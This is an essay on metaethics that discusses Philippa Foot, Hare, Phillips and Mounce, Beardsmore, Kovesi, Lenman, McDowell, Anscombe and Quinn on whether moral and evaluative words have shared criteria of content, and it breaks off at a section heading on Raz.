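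Foot then turns to a man who says that people have a duty to clasp their hands three times in an hour, does it himself, and praises others who do. She asks why we should take his remarks for moral judgements and not for part of some game. They could be moral judgements, but only against a special background that connects clasping one's hands with some human good or harm. For example, he might be a patient on a stroke ward, where the exercise helps people recover the use of their hands, and his children will have to look after him if he doesn't recover. He might well think that he owes it to them to do the exercise. Foot holds that without such a background, it is logically impossible to regard clasping one's hands as morally good.

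The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* compares these arguments with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Wittgenstein doubted that anyone could give a word a meaning just by attaching it to an inner sensation, because there would then be no difference between using the word correctly and seeming to. Similarly, if the hand-clasper's sense of obligation were enough to make his remark a moral judgement, it is unclear what would count as his misapplying the word "duty".

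### Whether "good" works like "rude"

Hare could accept everything Foot says about "rude" and still deny that it tells us much about "good". "Rude" and "courageous" are what philosophers now call thick words, which describe a thing in some detail as well as evaluating it. "Good" and "ought" are thin words, which describe very little. We can say that an act was rude but still a good thing to do. Foot mentions but sets aside occasions when a little rudeness is appropriate, and those are exactly the occasions when we use a thin word to give the final verdict.

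According to Woodhouse, Foot thinks that two things fix the criteria for "good": the noun it goes with and, in moral cases, the meaning of the word "moral". Nobody can decide that a good knife is a blunt one, because we know what knives are for. The noun doesn't help much with the man who keeps an odd number of pebbles on his window sill. He says that one *ought* to keep an odd number, not that his sill or his pebbles are good, so no noun supplies a standard. In his case Foot has to rely on the word "moral", or on the comparison with pride.

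The comparison with pride suggests that approval may have limits even when no noun sets them. But pride is a rather specialised attitude, so it isn't surprising that it needs a special kind of object. Liking seems much less demanding, since a person can like the smell of petrol without seeing it as an achievement, an advantage or anything else in particular. If calling something good mainly expresses a preference for it, as a prescriptivist might say, the argument from pride doesn't carry over. Foot's argument works only if calling something good is more like taking pride in it than like enjoying a smell. That seems right for moral praise, which people expect one another to defend, but it is less obvious that it holds for every use of "good".

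The "rude" argument therefore refutes the general claim that facts can never commit a speaker to an evaluation. It doesn't show that all evaluative words have equally strict rules, and Foot's own method would require her to examine them one at a time.

### Whether Foot has only made a ruling about "moral"

Another worry is that Foot has won by definition. When she says a pointless rule about hedgehogs isn't a moral rule, perhaps she is just reserving the word "moral" for codes that resemble her own. She thinks fear of this charge is the main reason philosophers put up with the formal view.

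Foot thinks the charge begs the question. It assumes that the hedgehog rule is a moral rule, so that refusing to call it one is legislating against other people's morality, but whether the rule is moral is the point in dispute. When people defend a rule in a way that has nothing in common with how we defend our moral beliefs, she says, we may be right to conclude that they have a non-moral point of view rather than a different moral outlook.

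Foot compares the case with etiquette and law. If a man invents a rule for himself on a whim, it is not a rule of etiquette, and nobody thinks we are favouring our own manners when we say so. Likewise, if each speaker of a foreign language applied a pair of words of approval and disapproval as he pleased, without regard to any recognised authority, those words couldn't mean "legal" and "illegal". Foot takes this to be a fact about law, not only about English. She notes that the comparison is limited, because etiquette and law are conventional and morality isn't. Authority and custom can't set the criteria for morality as they do for law, so harm and benefit must set them.

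Hare's account seems to count too many things as moral principles. Woodhouse quotes his view that the surest way to find out a man's moral principles is to study what he does. Mary Midgley's *Is Moral a Dirty Word* recalls Foot's reply to Hare about not treading on the lines of the pavement. Many people avoid the lines, some very persistently, and it would be strange to infer their moral principles from that habit.

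Friedrich Nietzsche, who said he wanted to increase suffering, is the obvious test of whether Foot's criteria are parochial. Foot accepts that he was a moralist, and says that if our criteria exclude him, they are wrong and we should look at them again. She doesn't think they exclude him, because he connects suffering with strength as opposed to weakness, and with individuality as opposed to conformity. She thinks we can see strength as a good thing, and that we connect individuality, if only vaguely, with originality and courage. The case would have been different if he had recommended suffering because it makes people absent-minded or puts lines on their faces.

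This answers the complaint that she is defending the morals of mid-century Oxford. It also shows how little her criteria exclude. If vague connections with originality and courage are enough, almost any code that people have lived by will pass, including some appalling ones. Foot's test rules out the pebbles but not a fanatic who thinks debtors deserve prison, since desert and discipline are recognisable moral considerations. She would have to argue with him about the benefits and the harm.

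### Keeping the principle without the word

The man with the pebbles might agree to stop saying that he has a *moral* duty and still keep an odd number of them. People evaluate their lives in ways that they don't think of as moral. Strawson (1961) observes in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* that people form pictures of ideal ways of living, that these pictures can be sharply opposed, and that one person may be captivated by different pictures at different times. Perhaps this man's ideal is a life in which he keeps an odd number of pebbles.

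Foot allows that someone who won't accept that moral considerations give him any reason to act can give up moral terms altogether. In the same year, Anscombe (1958) recommended in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that everybody drop the moral sense of "ought" if psychologically possible, because she thought it was left over from an earlier conception of ethics that no longer generally survives. So people can coherently give up moral vocabulary.

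But a person who gives up the word also gives up the thought that goes with it. If the hand-clasper has no background to offer, he can't keep a belief about duty under another name, just as a man who isn't proud of his hands doesn't become proud by calling his feeling something else. Someone might object that we could coin a new moral word with no rules about content. Foot replies that this assumes some feeling or attitude is what makes a word moral, which she has already argued against. The new word could play a part in the man's life without being a word for duty.

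He does lose something by this, because he can't accuse his neighbour of wronging anyone when she keeps four pebbles, and he will have trouble explaining what she should apologise for. But Hare could still say that the man's attitude to the pebbles is the same as before. Foot's 1958 argument gives a good reason to deny that the man's rule is a moral principle, but it doesn't show that he can't want an odd number of pebbles for its own sake, or that he is irrational to organise his life around them.

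### Foot's change of mind in 1972

In "Moral Beliefs", Foot had also tried to show that nobody could rationally be indifferent to the virtues. She argued that we all have reason to do what is in our interests, and that it is always in our interests to be virtuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compared this with bodily injury, since any rational person has a reason to avoid losing the use of his hands, whatever he wants, because he will need them for almost anything he tries to do. Foot thought we need the virtues in much the same way, because we live among people who can help or hinder us, and so we all benefit from practices of mutual respect and keeping promises.

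Foot's argument has difficulty with what she called the tight corner. Acting justly may usually benefit a person, but sometimes it does him great harm or even leads to his death. Foot's answer at the time was that we should consider the value of being a just person in general, not the harm done by one just act. It is then hard to explain why someone already in a tight corner should act justly when he can see that the act will ruin him.

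Foot gave up the attempt in 1972, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*. A hypothetical imperative tells someone what he should do given his desires or interests. If we tell a traveller to take a certain train because we think he is going home, we withdraw the advice when we learn that he is going somewhere else. But we don't withdraw the moral judgement "you should not have cheated him" when we learn that the cheat made money and has no regrets. Immanuel Kant concluded that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they bind us regardless of what we want. Many philosophers have taken this to imply that moral requirements give everyone a reason to act.

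Foot thinks this last step is a mistake, because rules of etiquette and club rules work the same way. Suppose a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room, and the member replies that he is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. The secretary will not say "Sorry, I was mistaken", since the rule still applies, but the member may have no reason to obey it. Foot says moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical in Kant's sense. A man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He needn't be irrational either, since she thinks irrational action in some way defeats the agent's own purposes, and his immorality may serve his purposes well.

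Foot agrees that a critic can correctly say that such a man morally *ought* to care about other people, but denies that this gives him a reason to start caring. She says that people who try to settle the matter by saying "ought" more emphatically are trying to give the word "a magic force", which she doesn't think morality needs. Someone can help others because he wants them to do well, and can act justly because he loves truth and liberty. Foot recalls the siege of Leningrad, when the city's defence depended on its citizens happening to care about it, and this doesn't seem to have worried them.

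The 1972 paper compares morality with etiquette, but Foot doesn't return to the private enterprise theory in it. In a footnote, she takes back the claim that virtue must benefit the agent but says she believes the rest of "Moral Beliefs" can stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stresses that she never stopped thinking that facts about human life give morality a definite content. Her objection to the hand-clasper therefore still holds. Foot also continued to hold that everyone has reason to look after his own interests, so she didn't make all reasons depend on what people happen to want.

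Foot abandoned one part of her attack on the idea that we can always refuse an evaluative conclusion. She can still say that a man who knows the facts about a swindle can't deny that it was dishonest, so long as he is talking about honesty at all, but she can no longer say that its dishonesty must give him a reason not to do it. She said she changed her view because justice requires us to be ready to act against our own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Gavin Lawrence, that her earlier view already allowed for this by defending justice in general rather than case by case. Her book *Natural Goodness* offered a new account of the virtues, and in a late paper she was still asking whether it is rational to act on a moral judgement when there are clear reasons against it and no ulterior reason for being just.

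Hare had worried that if shared criteria fixed the meaning of "wrong", Ben could agree that taking the cleaner's bicycle was wrong and then ask what that had to do with him. In 1972 Foot accepted that he could. If Ben doesn't care about the cleaner or about honesty, and will come to no harm himself, he may have no reason to leave the bicycle alone. The man with the pebbles, by contrast, does care about his rule. Caring can't make the rule a duty, but it is enough for a hypothetical "should", so if he finds six pebbles on the sill, he should take one away.

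## Where shared criteria come from and whom they bind

Foot argued that nobody can decide for himself what counts as evidence that an act is rude or wrong. She said less about why we have the criteria we do. Some philosophers think they belong to practices that people grow up in, such as promising and looking after children. In her later work, Foot traced them instead to the kind of living thing humans are. These answers have different consequences for outsiders. A creature might have no reason to judge by our criteria if it lacks our practices, on the first answer, or our nature, on the second.

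### Whether morality needs a point

In *On Morality's having a Point*, Phillips and Mounce begin with a comparison from Anscombe's 1958 article. Perhaps people need honesty and courage to flourish, just as a plant needs water. Telling a man he ought to be honest would then be like saying that somebody ought to water the plant. Both remarks would be about what something needs, and "ought" would have no special moral sense.

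Their 1965 article attacks this idea, and the comparison between plants and people does look less simple on inspection. A plant without water wilts, so we can say what it needs water for. It is harder to say what a person needs honesty for. If he needs it to get along with his neighbours, a charming liar may get along well without it. If he needs it to live decently, the need gives honesty no independent support, because honesty is already part of living decently.

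Phillips and Mounce think that morality doesn't need a justification of this kind. Among people who have the practice of promising, "I gave my word" is already a reason, and someone who asks what good keeping his word will do him hasn't found a gap in their reasoning. Ross had also treated promise-keeping as basic, but he appealed to self-evidence rather than to the practice.

This doesn't mean they agree with Hare. In a footnote, they praise Foot's 1954 paper on moral principles, in which she denied that Hare's test, what a man does, is enough to identify his moral principles. A person can't make promise-breaking admirable by deciding to admire it, any more than he can make a chess move legal by deciding to play it.

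Phillips and Mounce give the example of an argument about birth control between a scientific rationalist and a Roman Catholic housewife. The rationalist points to the harm that having many children may do to a woman's health, while the housewife speaks of the honour of bringing children into the world. They could agree about every medical fact and still disagree about birth control. Foot had said in her early papers that people can't choose what counts as harm, but neither the rationalist nor the housewife has chosen this. Each learnt to recognise harm and benefit within a way of life, and Phillips and Mounce deny that there is a neutral idea of human good to which both could appeal.

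The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. The housewife presumably accepts that a haemorrhage would harm her, but she thinks that some things are worth the risk and that the rationalist has left one of them out. So they agree enough about what counts as harm to follow each other's case. They disagree about how to weigh health against honour, and a theory of what human beings need won't settle that unless it already assumes an answer.

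### Judgements without grounds that nobody chose

R. W. Beardsmore, a colleague of Phillips, also thought that justification ends in moral judgements with no further ground. Whittaker, in *R. W. Beardsmore*, describes Beardsmore's examples of a trade unionist who couldn't cross a picket line and a doctor who couldn't refuse an emergency call. Nothing physically prevents them, but each would have to become a different person to do it. A critic might say that the doctor isn't really bound, because she could resign. Beardsmore replies that, by the same reasoning, God's commands wouldn't really bind a religious believer, because she could lose her faith.

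Beardsmore also says that he wouldn't consider selling his children into slavery. He knows that people in some societies have done so, and he admits that he would find it hard to justify his revulsion. But the fact that others sold their children doesn't show that he had the same options or picked his values from a range of alternatives. He didn't come to care for his children through anything like Hare's choice of a whole way of life.

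He also doesn't derive his care for them from a theory of what human beings need. Suppose a psychologist told him that children who stay with their parents grow up healthier. This might be true, but he is far more certain that he mustn't sell his daughter, and he would remain so even if the research turned out to be flawed. Whittaker compares this confidence with the certainties Wittgenstein discussed in *On Certainty*, which we don't base on evidence and normally have no reason to doubt.

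A slave trader might be just as certain. Perhaps he grew up among people who think it shameful to leave a debt unpaid when one has a daughter to sell, and he can't imagine bringing that disgrace on his family. He didn't choose his values either. Whittaker denies that Beardsmore's view leads to easy relativism, and says our most fundamental moral judgements can be both groundless and true. To treat the two ways of life as equally good, we would have to judge them from outside both, and Beardsmore thinks there is no value-neutral position from which to judge. He can therefore say that selling children is wrong, without adding "for us".

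This is a reasonable answer to somebody who worries that groundless convictions must be shaky, but it won't persuade the trader, who can defend his own convictions in the same way. Mounce, in *The Sources of Moral Disquiet*, lists the nature of moral disagreement among the main reasons people feel uneasy about ethics.

Mounce later moved towards a different view. Weston, in *Howard Mounce*, reports his criticism of the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that when the standards of two practices conflict, no appeal to an independent world can show which are better, and one set simply prevails. Mounce objected that if any standard could always give way to another, justification would never get started. He thought that a man is entitled to believe that it is raining because he went outside and looked. Looking can't settle an argument about birth control in this way, so the reply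 doesn't carry over directly to ethics. But Mounce also came to defend a form of realism on which human nature sets the standard for human life, which is close to the position that he and Phillips had attacked.

### How shared needs form concepts

If practices alone settle what is moral, the man's rule about pebbles would count as moral if his neighbours shared it. Suppose his whole village keeps an odd number of pebbles on every sill, scolds families who don't, and teaches the rule to its children. Phillips and Mounce could say that a shared habit isn't yet a moral practice, but they would have to explain the difference.

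Julius Kovesi, a Hungarian-born Australian philosopher and one of Foot's allies at Oxford, offered an explanation in *Moral Notions* (2004; first published in 1967). He starts with the example of a table, which can be round or square, made of wood or iron, with three legs or four. We can't define a table by listing such features. We sit with our knees bent and want a flat surface within reach, and someone who doesn't understand this need won't know which new pieces of furniture to call tables. Kovesi calls the variable features the notion's *material* elements and the reason for grouping them its *formal* element.

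We group actions in the same way. A man knocks over a teapot while reaching for the salt. Another day he jumps back from a wave and destroys a sandcastle. The two movements look nothing alike, but both are inadvertent. We have the notion of an inadvertent act because we need to excuse people for things they caused while trying to do something else.

Kovesi invents a word to show how people might form such a notion. A bus conductor prints a fivepenny ticket for a passenger who asked for a fourpenny one. He keeps it and later sells it to someone else, but by then it has expired, and an inspector demands an explanation. Other conductors have had the same trouble, and in the canteen they start calling such a ticket a "misticket". While only conductors use the word, it is just a way of complaining. But if the inspectors join the discussions and accept the word too, a conductor can tell an inspector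 that there is a misticket in the back. The excuse then works even if he is bad at explaining himself or the inspector dislikes him.

Kovesi's story fits both of Beardsmore's claims fairly well. The conductors have a reason for introducing the word, but they don't derive that reason from a theory of human good. And no conductor can decide alone what counts as a misticket. If one of them takes used tickets out of the box, sells them to passengers and calls them mistickets, he breaks the rules for using the word.

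Kovesi thinks that we form notions such as murder and cruelty in a similar way. Human wants enter these moral notions twice, because they give us a reason to form the notion and are part of what it is about. Scientific notions involve wants only in the first way. A meteorologist may classify clouds because he wants to predict something, but clouds have no wants. Kovesi adds that only "anybody's wants" can enter, meaning wants that any of us could share and recognise, so one conductor's grudge against his inspector can't become part of what "misticket" means.

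Kovesi describes a teacher who draws shapes on a blackboard and calls the ones with a pointed projection "taks". The pupils soon learn to pick out taks, but they have no idea what to do with the word. The villagers' rule has much the same problem. The villagers can count pebbles, but if nobody knows what the rule is for, they won't know what to say when a family puts out a marble or a lump of coal.

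It isn't obvious who "anybody" includes. The passengers didn't help form the notion of a misticket, and slaves had no say in what their owners called theft. Kovesi grants that not everybody has helped form our notions, and says that "anybody's wants" doesn't mean every person's wants. Still, his condition lets a critic point out to the slave trader that the girl's mother wants to keep her as much as he wants to keep his own children, so the trader's notion of what a parent may do leaves out a want he shares. Kovesi also expects notions to change. If mistickets became much more common, for example, somebody might reasonably ask whether inspectors should keep excusing them.

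### Judging a wolf as a wolf

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot looked for the source of moral criteria in facts about living things. She relied on work by the American philosopher Michael Thompson, who had studied sentences such as "Wolves hunt in packs". Together, such sentences describe a form of life, which includes how creatures of a certain kind develop, feed themselves and reproduce. They can be true without holding for every member of a species, or even for most. A lone wolf doesn't make the sentence about wolves false. Thompson's example is that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, which is true although most mayflies die before they can breed. We can use these descriptions to say what is wrong with a particular creature.

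Foot adds a condition. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but she assumes that the patch plays no part in the bird's way of life, so there need be nothing wrong with a blue tit that lacks one. Hunting in packs is different. We can set out her reasoning about a wolf that doesn't join in as follows:

1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. Hunting in packs is how wolves get their food.
3. This wolf eats what the others kill but never takes part in the hunt.
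4. So there is something wrong with it as a wolf.

Nobody's attitudes or decisions appear in the argument. Hacker-Wright explains in *Philippa Foot's Metaethics* that Foot calls this kind of goodness *natural goodness*. It belongs to living things and their parts, such as the roots of a tree. Foot distinguishes it from *secondary goodness*, which things have when they are good for a living thing, as the right soil is good for a plant.

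Foot thinks that we can judge human beings in the same way, although their lives involve much more than feeding and breeding. Her main example is keeping promises, and Moral Apologetics reports that she adopted Anscombe's story about why people need promises. People have to get one another to do things, and they usually can't do this by force. A farmer who can rely on his neighbour's word can lend him a horse in spring and expect help with the harvest. Someone who breaks his word whenever it suits him therefore has a defective will, much as the idle wolf is defective.

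Foot also discusses an explorer who had promised his servant never to photograph him. The explorer was tempted to do it while the servant was asleep, but he kept his promise. Foot thinks taking the photograph would have been wrong even if the servant never found out, because human beings need to be able to trust one another in situations like this.

Hare denied that facts about promising could produce an obligation. He thought that anyone who sincerely says that promises create obligations already subscribes to the rule that we should keep them. Foot could accept this account of the word "promise", because she bases her argument on what human beings need. Phillips and Mounce would object instead that she looks for a purpose behind promising when the practice doesn't need one.

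Disagreement about harm also causes more trouble in the human case, because people, unlike wolves, have opinions about how they should live. As Hacker-Wright observes, large amounts of bourbon will seem good to a person who thinks it best to live fast and die young, but not to one who values a long and sober life. Foot can say that the drinker is mistaken, but she can't prove it just by observing how human beings live, since many of them live like that. She needs a judgement about which ways of living are good for human beings, and the rationalist and the housewife may disagree about that too.

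### Lenman on plants and cheetahs

Foot thought plants raised a serious problem for expressivism, the view that evaluations express attitudes and the modern successor to Stevenson's emotivism. We can say that an oak has good roots without having any particular attitude to it. Another philosopher suggested to her that good roots are the ones we would choose if we were trees, which she evidently thought absurd.

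Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, defends expressivism against this objection. He borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of the kudzu, an invasive vine. Anybody who wants a kudzu at all wants a weak, stunted one that won't do too much damage. On Foot's view, a healthy kudzu is a good kudzu. Lenman isn't sure that people would agree. They usually call healthy plants good because they usually want plants to be healthy, and they may have extended the word to the kudzu out of habit. He doubts that anyone would call a flourishing smallpox virus a good one. If people did insist on calling a healthy kudzu good, Lenman thinks that they might be mistaken, and that botanists would lose nothing by saying "healthy" instead.

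Lenman's other examples come from Rosalind Hursthouse, who developed a theory similar to Foot's. She assesses animals by how well they survive and reproduce in the way characteristic of their species and, for some animals, by their enjoyment and social life. On this theory, a polar bear that protects its young is defective, and a male cheetah is not at fault for leaving his pregnant mate to hunt for herself. Lenman imagines a male cheetah who hunts for his pregnant mate instead. Biologists could call this behaviour defective, meaning only that it is uncharacteristic and doesn't help cheetahs survive or reproduce. But it would be strange to think that the cheetah ought to stop.

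Lenman also complains that Foot never mentions Darwin in *Natural Goodness*. We say that an organ is *for* something, but since Darwin we have known that this is shorthand for a long history of natural selection, which had no purpose. Foot says in a footnote that she is using "function" in its everyday sense, not the sense it has in evolutionary biology. Lenman replies that everyday biology can't be the foundation of ethics if our best science contradicts it.

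Foot has some defence against this last argument. Wolves feed themselves by hunting together, and this would be true however they came to do so. Lenman could agree, since he allows that some plants are healthy and others are not, but he doubts that such facts have any authority over what anyone should do. In his view, a greenhouse contains no reasons unless a person is inside it. This is a serious objection to basing ethics on life-forms, though not to what Thompson says about them.

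### The rational wolf

John McDowell raised a similar doubt in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) by imagining a wolf that acquires the power of reason. The wolf can now consider doing things that don't come naturally to wolves, such as idling through the hunt and still taking his share of the meat. He can agree that wolves need to cooperate to eat and still ask why *he* should cooperate, since the others will probably catch something without him. In a passage that Lenman quotes, McDowell writes that with the onset of reason "the nature of the species abdicates" from its authority over the individual.

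McDowell thinks that human beings acquire a second nature through their upbringing. A woman who has learnt to be just sees her neighbour's need as a reason to help, and doesn't have to infer this from facts about her species. McDowell's view is rather like Beardsmore's account of the doctor. It explains why a just person doesn't ask the wolf's question, but the wolf has not had that upbringing.

Foot answered more directly. In the 1990s she gave up her 1972 view that a villain may have no reason to reform, and argued that we have no idea of practical rationality, based on self-interest or anything else, that is independent of moral considerations. The wolf assumes that his own dinner gives him a reason to act but the pack's needs do not. Foot would ask why he thinks only acting for the pack needs a defence. On Hacker-Wright's reading of Foot, moral judgements express our understanding of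 ourselves as rational animals, rather than a zoologist's observations of human beings. He thinks we already rely on this understanding whenever we think about what to do. Someone who asks why human nature should matter to him is therefore already using the powers that Foot wants to assess.

This is a good answer to a wolf who thinks that selfishness is the only rational policy. It is less effective against one who isn't especially selfish but doesn't see why the needs of wolves should count. Lenman agrees with Foot that rationality isn't prior to morality, but he describes a gangster called Al who has no concern for his responsibilities to other people. Foot can insist that Al still has reasons to be decent, but Lenman says that neither she nor her allies explain what this means, given that nothing Al cares about would lead him to accept those reasons.

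Facts about practices don't give the wolf an answer either. If somebody tells him that this pack has always hunted together, he can ask why he should continue the tradition.

### How far human criteria reach

Suppose a visitor from another planet reasons as well as we do but has never made a promise, and her species leaves its young to fend for themselves. According to Phillips and Mounce, she couldn't decide for herself what our moral words mean, so she would have to use our criteria to judge whether we had broken a promise. But "you gave your word" would not yet be a reason for her, because she takes no part in the practice that makes it one. Beardsmore could still say without qualification that it would be wrong for her to sell our children, but he would have no deeper argument to convince her.

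Kovesi's account could include the visitor more easily. Hume had compared a young oak that destroys its parent tree with a man who kills his father. Kovesi replies that if oak trees had formed the notions of parricide and murder, rules would govern their lives as well as the laws of nature. He also imagines material objects that could think and feel and wanted to live together. Such creatures must have needs and share a life governed by rules, but they don't have to be human. On this view, if the visitor came to live with us, she would have to learn our notions, but her wants could also change them, just as the word "misticket" came to work differently when the inspectors joined the conductors and brought their own interests. But if she felt no pain and never needed to blame or excuse anyone, she would have little use for notions such as cruelty and inadvertence, and little to contribute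 to them.

On Foot's account, we would have to judge the visitor as a member of her own species. She might not be acting badly when she leaves her young, if that is how her species lives and raises the next generation. Hursthouse accepts that a good cuckoo is good at exploiting other birds. In the same way, a good member of some intelligent species might be very bad for human beings. We could call her bad for us and have excellent reasons to keep her away, but we couldn't say that anything was wrong with her. Our criteria would overlap with hers if both species had similar needs. For example, any creatures that depend on agreements probably need to be able to trust one another, but a solitary species might not.

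An artefact has no form of life in Thompson's sense, and its standards usually come from what people want it for. Hacker-Wright says we can test a toaster by plugging it in and toasting some bread. Thomson thinks a carpet is in good condition if it is in the condition people typically want carpets to be in. The maker doesn't always decide the standards, and buying and selling can add criteria of their own. Kovesi reports the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that before anyone manufactured levers, any object that would do the job was a lever, but now a customer who asks for one in a hardware shop won't accept a piece of scrap metal from the yard.

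We can use these standards to judge whether an artefact works, but not whether we should want it to. A nuclear missile may be in perfect working order, and many people would still call it bad. Hacker-Wright suggests that Foot could take this to mean either that the missile is bad for human beings or that nobody could use it without acting badly. In both cases we are judging the missile by what matters in human life, and its designers' purposes don't settle the question.

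Suppose that a lawnmower could think, and asked why it should cut grass. We could tell it that its makers built it for this purpose and that it would be a bad lawnmower if it stopped. It could accept both statements and still want a reason. Its position is worse than the rational wolf's in one respect, because hunting feeds wolves, whereas cutting grass may do the lawnmower no good. On Foot's account, it is unclear what natural goodness could mean for a thing that isn't alive. Kovesi would ask whether the lawnmower had wants of its own and could share a life with us under common rules. If it could, our moral notions might come to apply to its conduct as they do to ours, whatever its makers intended. This question is separate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A thinking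 machine might be able to pursue any goal and still be open to moral criticism for what it did, just as Al is.

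## Wanting something requires seeing a point in it: Anscombe and Quinn

On Foot's early argument, the man with the pebbles can still want an odd number of them, even if he can't believe he has a duty to keep them. Anscombe's account of wanting may rule this out too. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) argues that a person who wants something, in the sense of "want" that explains what people do, must see something good about it. She also thinks he can't decide for himself what sorts of thing count as good. If she is right, shared criteria limit what people can want, whether or not they ever make a moral judgement.

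### The saucer of mud

Anscombe suggests that anyone who thinks people can want just anything should go up to somebody and say, "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what for, and he should reply that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thinks that a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what was desirable about the mud. Perhaps the speaker wants to put it on a wasp sting, or it comes from the river he swam in as a boy. She calls it "fair nonsense" if he answers instead that philosophers have taught us that anything can be an object of desire, and that he merely happens to want this.

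The listener is looking for what Anscombe calls a *desirability characterisation*, a description of a wanted thing that shows what the person who wants it sees as good about it. "It will soothe the sting" is an example. Until the speaker gives such a description, the listener can keep asking what he wants the mud for.

Anscombe doesn't require people to see a point in everything they do on purpose. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, notes that Anscombe allows people to doodle for no reason at all. But "no particular reason" doesn't always make sense as an answer to why someone did something. If a man hunted out all the green books in his house, spread them carefully on the roof and gave that answer, we would suspect him of joking. Anscombe adds that if people could never give any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action. Her claim about wanting therefore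 concerns people who go after something for a reason and work out how to get it.

### Where the question "what for?" stops

Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* explains the idea with a farmer on his way to market. We ask why he wants to go, and he says he wants to buy a Jersey cow. We ask why he wants one, and he says any farm like his could do with one. We may have no idea why such a farm could do with a Jersey cow, but it would be absurd to ask him what good it is to have something he could do with. Similarly, if a man is running for a bus because he enjoys concerts, it is a little obtuse to ask why he wants what he enjoys.

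Hume's chain of reasons also stopped at pleasure, but Anscombe allows many other stopping places. Her slogan is *bonum est multiplex* ("good takes many forms"). A person can want something because it is pleasant, healthy or fitting, and doesn't have to want it under any particular one of these descriptions. Gosling explains that "it's a good thing to have" is not one of them, since saying it indicates only that the speaker has a desirability characterisation to offer. So the man who wants mud still hasn't given one if he says that mud is good.

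One of Anscombe's examples is a Nazi who is about to die and spends his last hour killing Jews. He explains that this is what befits a Nazi. Anscombe thinks there is no point in asking him "what for?" again, because he has told us what he sees as good about the killing. We can understand his answer and still think that somebody should stop him, and Anscombe doesn't think it protects his reasoning from attack. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, observes that she prefers to set moral dissent aside at this point, and that she leaves to ethics, "if there is such a science", the question of whether anyone must prefer a greater good to a lesser one.

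The Nazi example also raises the question of how wrong a person can be about the good of what he wants. Suppose a man buys a tonic because he believes it will cure his cough, but it is only coloured water. He can still want it, because curing a cough is a form of good. Now suppose he says the good of the tonic is that its label has eleven letters, and he has nothing to add. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes Anscombe's condition that the good the agent conceives, perhaps falsely, "must really be one of the many forms of good". Having eleven letters on the label doesn't meet this condition, even if the man has counted correctly. Presumably the Nazi does meet it, because acting as befits what one is can be a good thing, although he applies the idea monstrously.

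This is close to what Foot said about pride. Her gardener could be proud of a prize he hadn't won, but not of just anything.

Anscombe doesn't give a complete list of the forms of good, so it can be unclear whether a strange want aims at one of them. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, suggests starting with needs. If a description shows that an object meets a need the person recognises, we stop asking why he wants it. But Platts warns against assuming that we already know every such description. He imagines an outsider who joins in the rituals of a foreign community, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday morning. One day the outsider finds that he wants to do this himself, though he can't yet say what is good about it. Platts calls this a halfway house. The outsider sees the ritual as somehow desirable, and because people can catch the desire from one another,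 he has a reason to keep looking for the words. He may come to recognise a good that he had missed.

So a listener who can't see the point of something shouldn't immediately conclude that it has none. This caution is sensible and makes Anscombe's view less parochial, but it also makes the view harder to apply, because the man who wants the mud might later be able to explain why.

### Wanting breakfast

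Gosling has a more mundane worry. A man on holiday wanders round a small town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. Someone asks him what he wants breakfast *for*, which has never occurred to him. He may agree that breakfast is enjoyable and keeps one going until lunch, but he has only just thought of these justifications, so they can't have sent him out to look for a restaurant. Yet he is plainly reasoning about how to get what he wants.

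Anscombe could count breakfast itself as a form of good, but then she would have trouble excluding lunch and tea. Or she could say that the man's reasoning is second-rate. Gosling finds this fairly plausible, since the man has never considered whether breakfast matters, but doubts that it shows any inadequacy in the man. Gosling suspects that health and pleasure are rather like breakfast, in that people pursue them so regularly that nobody questions it.

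If that were the whole explanation, the mud would differ from breakfast only in being unusual, which Anscombe denies. She seems to be right. A woman who sleeps in a hammock on her roof because she loves listening to owls wants something very unusual, but she isn't puzzling. The tourist's case does show that Anscombe asks too much if she requires people to have the good of a thing in mind whenever they pursue it. The tourist only needs to be able to recognise that good when someone mentions it. The man with the pebbles, by contrast, has heard all the obvious suggestions and rejected them.

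### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn directed the argument at a different target in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993). He imagined a man in a peculiar state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't mind if the radio isn't tuned to a station. He isn't trying to achieve anything beyond having the radio on.

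We can set out Quinn's argument in steps:

1. Suppose that a desire is only a state that disposes someone to act in a certain way.
2. The radio man is in such a state.
3. The state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one that other reasons might outweigh.
4. So a bare disposition to do something gives nobody a reason to do it.
5. If ordinary desires do help to justify what we do, this must be because they involve something more, namely seeing something good in what we want.

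The argument depends on the third step. Suppose the man is hurrying to catch a train when he passes a shop window full of radios that are turned off. If he will be miserable until he turns them on, he has some reason to stop, because misery is bad. But in Quinn's example he has only the disposition to turn them on, without the misery, and it is hard to see what he would lose by walking on.

Quinn was attacking a view he called subjectivism. On this view, as Lenman reports, attitudes that can't be true or false are central to moral thought, and Quinn lists prescriptions and decisions among these attitudes, along with desires. His argument therefore bears on Hare. If Ben's ultimate decision only disposes him to live in a certain way, Quinn would say it gives him no more reason to live that way than the radio man has to reach for the switch.

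Quinn's example also avoids an obvious objection to Anscombe's, that a want may baffle us only because we lack imagination. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, explains that Anscombe asks whether a man who claims to want something makes sense at all, while Quinn's example is about whether an action makes sense to the person doing it. The radio man has no idea what the point of turning on a radio is, so he would be as puzzled as anyone watching him.

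### Raz and the guise of the good

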